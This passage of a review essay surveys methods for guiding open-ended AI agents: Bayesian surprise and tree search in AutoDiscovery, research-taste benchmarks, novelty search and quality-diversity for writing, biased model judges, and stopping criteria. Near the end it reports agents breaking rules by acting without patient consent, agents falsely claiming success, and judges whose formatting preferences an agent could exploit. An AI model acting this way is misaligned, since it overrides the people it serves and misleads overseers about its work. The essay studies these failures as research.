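For the comparison, Agarwal and colleagues use a Beta distribution over θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Its density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). They start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of θ as equally likely. Each "true" adds 1 to a, and each "false" adds 1 to b. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later distribution and the earlier one, computed with an integral over θ instead of a sum over hypotheses.

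Suppose the system asks the model whether a hypothesis is true ten times before an experiment and ten times after it, and the model answers "true" eight times before and once after. The first ten answers give Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. Adding the second ten, one "true" and nine "false", gives Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The divergence is about 2.4 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The second mean is still close to 0.5, even though nine of the ten later answers were "false", because the method adds the new answers to the old ones instead of replacing them.

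Besides a large divergence, surprise requires the mean to move from one side of 0.5 to the other, or exactly to 0.5. Otherwise the surprise counts as zero, because the model's confidence has changed but its conclusion has not. In the example, the mean crosses 0.5.

Oddly, this condition can reject a finding with a large divergence and accept one with a small divergence. If all ten answers were "true" before the experiment and only three were afterwards, the divergence would be larger, at 3.1 nats, but the mean would fall only from 0.92 to 0.64 and the finding would get no reward. If the number of "true" answers fell from six to four, the divergence would be just 0.26 nats, but the mean would reach 0.5 and the finding would count. It would get the same reward as the finding with a divergence of 2.4 nats, because the reward is 1 for any finding that meets the condition and 0 for any other.

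The size of the surprise also depends on how many times the system queries the model. With 100 queries and the same proportions of answers, the surprise in the first example would be about ten times larger, even though the model's belief would be the same. The number of nats is therefore useful only for comparing hypotheses that the system tested in the same way.

### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, and the model sees the experiments and results along that branch when it proposes the next. To decide where to grow the tree, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It starts at the root and moves towards the branch with the highest value of

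(surprises in the branch)/N + C√(2 ln Nₚ/N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, Nₚ is the number of visits to the hypothesis it grew from, and C sets how much the search explores. Say C is 1 and a hypothesis with 55 visits has two branches. One has produced 20 surprises in 50 visits, so its value is 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. The other has produced one surprise in five visits, and its value is 0.20 + 1.27 = 1.47. The search goes to the second branch, which has done worse so far but has had less of a chance. A further rule allows a hypothesis more offshoots the more often the search visits it, so that the model doesn't pour the whole budget into variations on its first idea.

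Agarwal and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared tree search with simpler strategies, such as proposing every hypothesis independently, following one long chain, or always extending the most successful branch. Tree search produced 5 to 29 percent more findings that counted as surprising than the other strategies did, and it performed best on 17 of the 21 datasets. They used GPT-4o to judge surprise in every case, so the results show that tree search is good at finding what GPT-4o rates as surprising, but not whether those findings are worth having.

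To test this, they had people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects rate findings from four of the datasets, with three people per finding. They compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on the model's own judgment of whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 is the highest.

| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
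|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

In the first column, asking the model whether something was surprising worked far worse than checking whether its beliefs had changed. Not all the raters were experts in the subject, but the figure was still 0.62 among those who knew it best.

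Interest and usefulness hardly differed between the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these notions are too vague to guide a search. But the results could also mean that the findings from Bayesian surprise were more surprising than the others without being more valuable.

### Surprising, important or wrong

Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because Feng Shi and James Evans found in 2023 that papers with improbable combinations of ideas tend to have more impact. This finding supports their choice less than it seems to, because before publication, authors and reviewers discard most of the surprising results that are trivial or mistaken. An agent's findings haven't been screened in this way.

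Some findings will count as surprising only because the model has little information about the field. The human ratings suggest that this isn't usually so, at least for GPT-4o and these datasets. Other findings may surprise people too but be unimportant, such as a link between the length of a survey answer and the day of the week.

Mistakes are a more serious worry, because a bug in the code can produce an unexpected result. Two people checked 175 experiments from one dataset and judged about 98 percent to be valid and faithfully carried out. This is reassuring about experiments in general, but errors would be more common among the surprising ones. If 500 experiments produced 150 surprising findings, and ten of those findings came from the only ten faulty experiments, the error rate would be 2 percent overall but about 7 percent among the surprising findings.

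If an agent tests 500 relationships that don't exist and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5 percent of the time, it will make about 25 false discoveries. AutoDiscovery's reward doesn't correct for this. After an experiment, the system prompts the model for its belief in the hypothesis. The prompt includes the hypothesis and the results, but not how many other hypotheses the system has tried on the same data.

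The model switched from accepting a hypothesis to rejecting it more often than the reverse, so many of the surprises were expected relationships that the data failed to show. But a study of 40 fish may be too small to reveal a real effect, and a model that treats "no significant difference" as "false" will then register a surprise that the data don't justify.

An agent could guard against flukes by setting aside part of the data at the start and repeating each surprising test on it. About one of the 25 false discoveries would pass the same threshold again. Repeating the test would not catch a bug in code that both tests share. It also would not help if the dataset is too small, and splitting the data would make that problem worse.

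### Beliefs that keep up with the findings

The original AutoDiscovery also asks for the model's belief before each experiment without mentioning earlier results. Suppose it finds that income doesn't predict body weight in a dataset where the model expected a link. It can then test for the same link in women, in people over 40 and in city dwellers, and count the lack of a link as a surprise each time, although a person would have stopped being surprised after the first or second result.

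*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking what it believes. It also uses a simpler measure of surprise, in which the model chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A finding is surprising if the average score moves by at least 0.3.

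In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the old method counted an average of 85 surprises. Updating the beliefs reduced this by a net 32, or about 37 percent. More than half of the old surprises weakened or disappeared, but some findings became surprising only in light of earlier ones, such as an exception to a pattern the agent had just established. Showing the model all the earlier findings worked slightly worse than showing it 25, and required far more computation in longer runs.

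Experts judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, fewer than the model's updated beliefs suggested.

The obvious remedy is to reward the search only for what remains surprising. Agarwal and colleagues tried this, and it made almost no difference to the number of such findings. The reward affects which branch the search returns to, but the original system then picked at random from the hypotheses that the model had proposed there, stale ones included. So they changed how it picks:

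- It discards a hypothesis if earlier findings have already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since the agent can probably guess the result.
- Among the rest, it prefers the one least similar to what it has already tested.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search, whereas the original system did so only at the end.

With all three changes, runs of 500 hypotheses produced 30.62 percent more findings that were still surprising under updated beliefs, or about 41 more per run. Removing duplicates seems to account for around half of that gain, because it fell to 13 percent when the original search also removed them. Better beliefs helped the agent decide which experiments to skip. They hardly helped as a reward, since going back to the old reward in the full system again made little difference.

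The gain also comes partly from how it is measured. The system skips hypotheses that earlier findings would help predict, and the researchers then count how many of its findings the same model couldn't predict from earlier ones. No human ratings show whether the extra findings are better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when the evidence is conflicting. The filter could also discourage replication, which surprising results need most.

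### A wider range of ideas

Variety also helps agents working on a fixed problem. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss et al., 2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and found that agents with more diverse ideas performed better across different models and scaffolds. This is probably because ideas often fail in practice. If each idea has a 30 percent chance of working, an agent that tries five unrelated ideas has an 83 percent chance that at least one works, compared with 30 percent if all five are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together.

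Current agents seem to have trouble producing that variety. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang generated 37,802 ideas with four agent frameworks and six language models, starting from shared sets of papers, and concluded that such agents narrow the search instead of broadening it. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist's idea stage, run on its own, was among the methods that produced the most feasible ideas, but its ideas were the least original of those compared when it used GPT-5.4. This tradeoff may be reasonable for a system that has to finish a paper, since an idea close to existing work is easier to carry out.

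The same paper proposes a remedy called the Creative AI Researcher, which builds a proposal over several rounds by editing a graph of concepts from earlier work. The methods it proposed were more novel than those of The AI Scientist. They were also more feasible than those of another idea-generating agent, though not significantly more novel, so an agent can avoid some of the trade-off between novelty and feasibility.

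MLE-bench scores each attempt, so an agent can try several ideas and keep the best. An agent that picks its own research question has no such score, so generating more ideas doesn't help it choose among them. It needs judgement, which researchers often call taste.

### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, each in response to one of 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

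Researchers agreed so little about which proposals were better that it was hard to build a test from their judgements. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was 68 percent for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where a strongly confident researcher had, after discussion, scored one at least two points higher than the other, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

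The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including models that did very well on other tests. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, apparently because they had been grading the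 proposals as answers to it. An agent that judges ideas by how well they fit its instructions will favour ideas its user could already have thought of.

More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at the highest, but it didn't reliably help the others.

### Choosing experiments

Other results published within two months of TASTE look very different. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and test the last two. They wrote eight machine learning problems with no published solutions, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40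 hours on one high-end graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard. The measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. For leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of the same acceleration, so the models have mostly become faster at reaching good solutions.

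The experts still did some things better. The strongest ones first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. An agent that chooses questions based on surprising results would be especially prone to this mistake, because it would seek out unusual results.

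Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether the models had new ideas. They used Claude Fable 5 to sort 540 final submissions into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, modifying a known part, and inventing a new one. It found no inventions in these or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human submissions contained none either, and 92 percent of them tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The problems evidently rewarded skilful use of known methods, so they can't show whether the models are less inventive than people.

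An agent with a clear target may not need a person's ideas to start from. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. Public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the agents' results.

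### Why good experiments don't imply good questions

TASTE and TasteVal are consistent with each other because they test different abilities and judge them in different ways. In TasteVal, the model learns after each experiment whether the score went up, and it can recover from a poor choice. TASTE requires it to judge a plan that nobody has carried out. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something in between by hiding the score on four of their problems and telling the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion, but with so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The models built their own tests in response, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

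TasteVal scores a model against what happened, whereas TASTE scores it against people's preferences. TASTE would therefore mark a model wrong for disagreeing with the researchers, even if the model were the better judge of which project would succeed.

A test in political science avoids some of these differences because the same judges assess both abilities in the same proposals. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a way to answer it. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would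 teach them more if nobody yet knew the answers.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9 percent of the time. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 produced designs that beat his more than half the time, largely because they had learned to look for natural experiments, where an accident of law or history separates cause from effect. But the graders still mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable. So the gap between designing experiments and choosing questions appears even when the field, the proposals and the judges are the same. The comparison is hard for the models, since highly cited papers are the ones whose questions turned out well.

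However, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers consider two explanations. Models may lack a sense of what makes a question important, or the quality of a question in a field like politics may not be definite enough for a model to learn. They add that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The low agreement among the researchers in TASTE before discussion fits the second explanation, but agreement improved after discussion, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from careless reading.

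It would help to carry out a random selection of proposals, including some that experts rejected, and see which ones lead to results that other researchers use, because asking more people for their opinions won't settle the question. This would take years in most fields, but it may already be practical in machine learning, where an experiment can take an afternoon.

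## What can guide an agent in creative work?

An agent that writes fiction needs some guide other than the experiments a research agent can run, because no experiment can settle whether a story was worth writing.

Creative work is usually defined as both new and valuable, but neither quality works as a reward by itself. Novelty alone is too easy to achieve. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so an agent could type at random and practically never repeat itself. Rewarding value alone leads to imitation. Once an agent has found a kind of story that readers like, it can get the same reward by writing nearly the same story again, and it risks getting less if it tries something else. Adding the two rewards together doesn't settle how much worse a story may be in exchange for being different.

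### Art as something to learn from

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that people enjoy art, music and jokes because of compression progress, the same reward for finding shorter descriptions that he proposed for curious agents. In his account, the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one the observer can describe in the fewest bits, and a thing is interesting only while that number is falling. Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to store a song at the first hearing, 700 at the second and 690 at the third. The song is most beautiful at the third hearing, but it was far more interesting at the second, when its description shrank by 300 bits rather than 10.

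On this account, a song gets boring after ten plays in a row because the listener has nothing left to learn from it. Music with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality is boring too, because the listener can't find the pattern. Schmidhuber suggests that this is why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more than others do. Random text would have no value, and a competent imitation would have little because its readers already know the patterns.

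Schmidhuber deliberately excludes from his theory the pleasure of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, but such associations may be much of the reason a story matters to its readers. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why people reread novels whose plots they know well. He could reply that they find new patterns each time, but that reply means little unless someone measures the savings in compression. He calls his evidence anecdotal and suggests experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

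An agent that used this reward would also need to know whose compression to measure. A language model that has read thousands of detective stories would learn almost nothing from one that delights a ten-year-old. To write for the child, it would have to estimate what the child will learn, which is harder than measuring its own progress.

### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by turning the position of every point into a shade of grey or a colour. Users picked the pictures they liked from a small set, and the program made altered copies for the next round. Users could publish their results for others to continue breeding. One chain of choices led to a picture of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

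Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again with the same software, using a score for similarity to the finished picture in place of human choices. They made 20 attempts at each picture, with up to 30,000 generations per attempt.

| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts (of 20) | Average generations when successful |
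|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed attempt at the skull went through about 4.5 million pictures, compared with 1,110 in 74 generations of 15. The search discarded the doughnut because it scored low on similarity to the skull. Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate score would have made this problem worse. Even the successful attempts produced clumsy networks, with about 26 connections for the crescent versus seven in the original.

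This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there. It is weaker evidence for having no goal, because the researchers chose the skull after someone had found it. Picbreeder users who set out to make a particular picture usually failed as well. Searching without a target found something good, but nobody could have predicted what it would be, so this method may suit someone who wants an interesting picture but not someone who needs a skull.

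Picbreeder also had a criterion at every step, which was that a person found the picture appealing. An agent working alone needs a substitute, and Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes novelty as a proxy for that interest. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), an algorithm called novelty search scores each result x by its average distance from the k most similar results so far:

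ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are those neighbours. If k is 3 and the distances are 1, 2 and 6, the novelty is 3. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends, and measured distance by where the robots finished. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because robots got stuck in dead ends near it. Novelty search, which ignored the exit, solved it in 39.

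They then removed two of the outer walls, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 of 100. The number of possible behaviours did not cause the failure, since novelty search still worked in the closed maze when the researchers described each robot's path with 400 numbers instead of two. In that maze, a robot had to learn to steer before it could get anywhere new.

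Writing is more like the open maze. An agent can always produce new text by changing the names, moving the story to another planet or abandoning grammar, without having to write better. Novelty can guide a writer only if something else rules out these easy ways of being different.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms rule them out by making works compete only with others of the same kind. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, applied one of them, MAP-Elites, to writing. For poems, they set up a grid with five genres and five tones, and the algorithm repeated these steps:

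1. Pick a poem from the grid at random.
2. Have GPT-4 rewrite it as a different poem in another genre and tone.
3. Have GPT-4 decide which genre and tone the new poem is closest to, and rate its quality from 1 to 10.
4. Put the new poem in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a poem with a lower rating.

Suppose a smaller grid contains four poems with these ratings:

| | Happy | Dark |
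|---|---:|---:|
| Haiku | 8 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 7 | empty |
| Limerick | 9 | empty |

If the agent rewrites the happy limerick as a dark sonnet that rates 5, the sonnet goes into the grid, although it is worse than every other poem there. A happy haiku that rates 7 doesn't, because the grid already has a better one. An agent that kept only its four best poems would keep the haiku and discard the sonnet. In the grid, the sonnet can become the starting point for something better. *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* makes this argument about Picbreeder's pictures, where a grid could have kept the doughnut until it became the starting point for another picture.

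The sum of the ratings measures the whole collection, and the sonnet raises it from 30 to 35. In the full experiment, the grid method reached 130 out of a possible 250 after 200 poems. Asking GPT-4 for 200 poems without guidance reached 76, and rewriting the same first poem each time reached 99. But the grid method left some cells empty, including limericks, until Bradley and colleagues told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for. The improved version did about as well as asking for a good poem of a random genre and tone each time, so asking directly may be enough when someone can name the kinds in advance.

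The grid method showed less benefit in human ratings than in the model's. In tests on opinion pieces and stories, human readers gave it 0.772 for quality and variety combined, and gave repeated sampling from one fixed prompt 0.767. They rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on average. The readers were the researchers and some colleagues, but they didn't know which method had produced each text.

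People also have to choose the categories the grid sorts work into. One version sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero. Many of the resulting stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters, which a writer would naturally care about.

### How alike models' writing is

Instead of choosing which kinds of draft to write, an agent could generate many drafts, or combine drafts from several models, and hope for variety. This works only if the drafts differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave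 similar answers. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They found that answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so if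 given the same request.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories that people and ten models wrote for the same 44 prompts, taken from a Reddit forum where people post short stories. Readers saw one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot and themes. An automatic method that agreed with the readers 82 percent of the time then made many thousands more comparisons. When the first story was by a model, the method chose a person's story over a model's as the more similar one 9 to 17 percent of the time. Even when the first story was by a person, it chose the other person's story over a model's only 30.8 percent of the time.

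That last figure makes sense if people's stories vary widely and models' stories cluster near the middle, since a story in the middle is closer to most stories than a randomly chosen one is. A story from the middle can still be good, and the sameness becomes obvious only to someone who reads many of them, which an agent judging one draft at a time never does. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese models' continuations of novels, in which a hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs.

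Prompting can make models' ideas somewhat less repetitive. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither raising the temperature nor telling models what to avoid did much to vary the models' plots.

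Revision doesn't necessarily restore variety. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people or models revised one another's stories in a chain. The human stories received lower ratings but varied much more. Over two rounds of revision, the human stories became more alike, while the models' stories became only slightly more varied.

### Training for quality and variety together

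Training for quality alone can make a model's answers even more alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. The model writes several answers to each request, and a classifier identifies which ones are essentially the same in meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it.

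In one example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, so a bug joke with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.6, while one of the other jokes with a quality of 0.7 gets 0.7. Gibberish with a quality of zero gets no reward, however unusual it is.

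The table shows results for two Llama models. The creative writing score comes from a benchmark in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades the writing. Variety is the average number of distinct answers on another benchmark.

| Model | Training | Creative writing score | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 636 | 5.28 |
| | Quality only | 659 | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 905 | 5.49 |
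| 70 billion parameters | None | 737 | 2.95 |
| | Quality only | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 1,531 | 4.26 |

For the smaller model, training for quality removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept it near its original level. Surprisingly, the judge also rated DARLING's writing higher. Li and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a model that keeps trying different kinds of answer has more chances to find a good one. The higher rating may also reflect the judge's taste, because DARLING did especially well on originality and avoiding clichés.

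In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) use a threshold instead of multiplying. Their quality score averages three yes-or-no checks of whether the story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary about itself. Only stories that reach the threshold can earn a further reward for diversity. This reward depends on how evenly a group of stories covers different genres, styles and tones, and on how few names the stories share. An incoherent story always scores −1. With a threshold of 2/3, and leaving aside a separate length penalty, a coherent and highly unusual story that ignores the prompt and stops halfway earns 1/3, while an ordinary one that passes two checks earns at least 2/3.

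On average, this raised the measures of diversity by more than 9 percent compared with other methods. But the checks test only whether a story is acceptable, so a model could earn the diversity reward with one predictable romance, one predictable horror story and so on. The method spreads stories across kinds that people have listed, as the poem grid does with poems, and doesn't reward new kinds.

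### Models as judges

All these methods need a way to score quality, usually another language model. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) and *RISE-RL* (2026) also report gains in quality and diversity using automatic judges. Several other studies from 2026 suggest that these judges' preferences differ from those of human readers.

The largest gap between model judges and people appears in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. A panel of model judges preferred the reasoning models' stories 98.3 percent of the time, while people preferred them 55.2 percent of the time. The same kind of judge had agreed well with people on earlier stories, so a judge that agrees with people about one generation of writing can disagree with them about the next.

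Judges also tend to favour machine writing in general. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity, and it strongly favoured machine-written stories even though nothing identified the authors. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that judges preferred models' versions of academic paper sections to the published originals 63.5 to 84.6 percent of the time.

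Some of these preferences are easy to exploit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested models and people on 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of five model judges almost always chose the formatted version, while people agreed with one another barely more often than chance. An agent rewarded by such a judge would learn to add formatting.

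Originality seems especially hard to judge. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) found that automatic scores followed human ratings most closely on structure and coherence. For originality, automatic scores were higher with one way of giving instructions and human ratings were higher with the other, though the human difference was not statistically clear. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human ratings per answer, found that models' scores matched the average rating less well when people disagreed. The average is also least useful in these cases, because a story that half its readers love and half dislike can get the same score as one that everybody finds passable.

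An agent that judges its own drafts may rate them highly for the same reasons it wrote them. *LLM Review* (2026) reports a possible case of this self-preference. Stories by GPT-4o received the highest scores from a judge in the same model family, but did less well on simple measures of novelty that don't use a model.

Selection then magnifies the judge's mistakes, much as a search for surprising results picks out faulty experiments. If five of 100 drafts contain a flourish that earns the judge's top score but annoys readers, an agent that keeps the five highest-scoring drafts keeps only those. Bradley and colleagues saw signs of this in their search. The model's ratings mostly matched people's, except among texts rated between 0.995 and 1, which the search was most likely to keep.

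They suggest combining several models, hoping that each has different blind spots. The study of psychological depth gives this little support, since all five of its judge configurations favoured the reasoning models in 87 to 99 percent of clear decisions. *Aligning Autoresearch* instead adjusts the judge's marking criteria until they rank expert writing above the models' versions. The adjusted criteria also ranked expert writing higher on papers not used for the adjustment. This method depends on having good human examples of the same task, and the criteria might also reward signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality.

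Models seem better at judging whether two stories are similar than at judging which is better. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with readers 81 percent of the time about which stories were similar, while readers agreed with each other 86 percent of the time. The model judges of psychological depth agreed with people only 64.9 percent of the time about which story they preferred. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that an agent could sort its drafts by kind and discard near-copies, then ask a person to choose which to develop.

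This would be close to what Picbreeder did, but reading stories takes much longer than looking at pictures. At five minutes per story, reading 15 stories in each of 74 rounds would take more than 90 hours.

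## How does an agent persist, and know when to stop, without a completion signal?

A completion signal shows an agent that its task is finished, as when a proof checker accepts a proof. Open-ended work has few of these signals, so an agent may give up too early or continue long after it has stopped making progress. An agent that writes stories, for example, has to decide when to stop revising, since it could always improve a draft a little more.

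### Goals that end and goals that don't

Some goals have an end state. An agent that is fixing a bug has finished when the program works. Other goals are conditions to maintain, such as keeping a database free of duplicates. The agent may have nothing to do for a week, but it hasn't finished, because someone could add a duplicate tomorrow. Other goals can always be improved on, such as making a program faster or explaining a disease better. The agent should stop working on these when the next improvement is no longer worth the resources it would take.

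A goal with an end state can still be unreachable, for instance if the agent is trying to prove a false statement. The agent may also fail to recognise whether it has reached its goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models as agents in simulated physical environments. When agents correctly reported success, they did so within one or two steps after reaching the goal, on average. But 65 to 88 percent of false reports, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress.

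When work could always be improved, people can set a threshold for when it is done. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* describes a command that does this for Claude. The user might ask for a score of 90 on a standard test of web pages, with at most five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, another model checks the condition and makes the agent continue if the page falls short. This works well when a number captures what the user wants, but someone who asks for an interesting discovery has no such number.

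### Substitutes for a completion signal

| Substitute | When the agent stops | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A program's checks pass | It misses whatever it doesn't test |
| Rubric | The work meets a list of criteria | Work can fit the criteria without being better |
| Budget | Time, money or steps run out | It ignores the state of the work |
| The agent's own verdict | The agent considers the work finished | It is usually too generous |
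| Another model's verdict | A second model considers it finished | It can be generous too, and long effort can look like success |

A verifier that checks only outcomes can accept runs in which the agent broke rules. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by ordering a walker. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 28 percent of those 921 they broke a rule along the way, often by acting without the patient's consent.

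In a post on long-running agents, Anthropic describes an experiment in which one agent designed web pages and another graded them against a rubric covering design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Scores generally rose over several rounds and then levelled off, but the engineer running the experiment sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Including the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike.

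The same engineer found that a model grades work poorly without careful prompting. Early versions of the grader found real faults in software, classed them as minor and approved the work anyway. Still, making a separate grader sceptical was easier than making an agent critical of its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that model judges also treated long, complex series of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read information and changed nothing.

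A budget at least keeps an agent from running forever. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that common frameworks let developers limit turns, but that the limit has to cover the loop that repeats. For instance, a limit on each agent's turns may not stop two agents that keep restarting each other.

### When another try is worth its cost

Stopping is a search problem, in which an agent can pay for another experiment or settle for its best result so far. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version in 1979. A searcher faces a row of closed boxes, knows what each one costs to open and the odds of each prize inside, and keeps only the best prize. As *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, each box has a reservation value σ, which solves

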